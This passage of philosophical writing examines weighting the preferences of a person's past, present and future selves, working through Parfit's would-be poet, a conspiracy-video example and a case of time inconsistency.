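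Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from Derek Parfit that suits this proposal. Derek longs to be a poet, but if he became one he would come to dislike the life. Suppose his present self gives a poet's life 10 and an ordinary life 4. His future self would give the poet's life 2, or the ordinary life 5, depending on which he had chosen. With equal weights, the poet's life averages 6 and the ordinary life 4.5, so he should become a poet. If his present self has a weight of only 0.2, the averages are 3.6 and 4.8, so he should choose the ordinary life.

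The proposal has to compare utilities between a person's successive selves, which raises the same problem of scale as uncertainty about Sam's values. A common scale might be easier to find for these selves than for different people, because the selves share memories and many attitudes. But a religious conversion or a serious illness could leave them with little in common on which to base a scale.

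Averaging also gives weight to selves that exist only because of the choice. Suppose Bob has ten daily selves with equal weight. The first objects to conspiracy videos, but if he started watching them, the other nine would approve. If they all feel equally strongly, the average favours turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist. To avoid this, Pettigrew's method would need to give such selves smaller weights, but the formula doesn't determine how small. Giving weight to past selves raises the opposite worry, that a person might have to honour childhood ambitions they no longer care about.

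The weights can also make the agent inconsistent over time. It seems natural to give the present self the most weight and more distant selves less. Suppose Monday's self values X at 1 and Y at 0, Tuesday's self has the opposite values, and each day the present self gets a weight of 0.7 and the other self 0.3. On Monday, X scores 0.7 and Y scores 0.3, so the agent plans to choose X on Tuesday. On Tuesday, the scores are reversed, so the agent chooses Y. Fixing each self's weight would prevent this, but then the present self would get no extra weight for being present.
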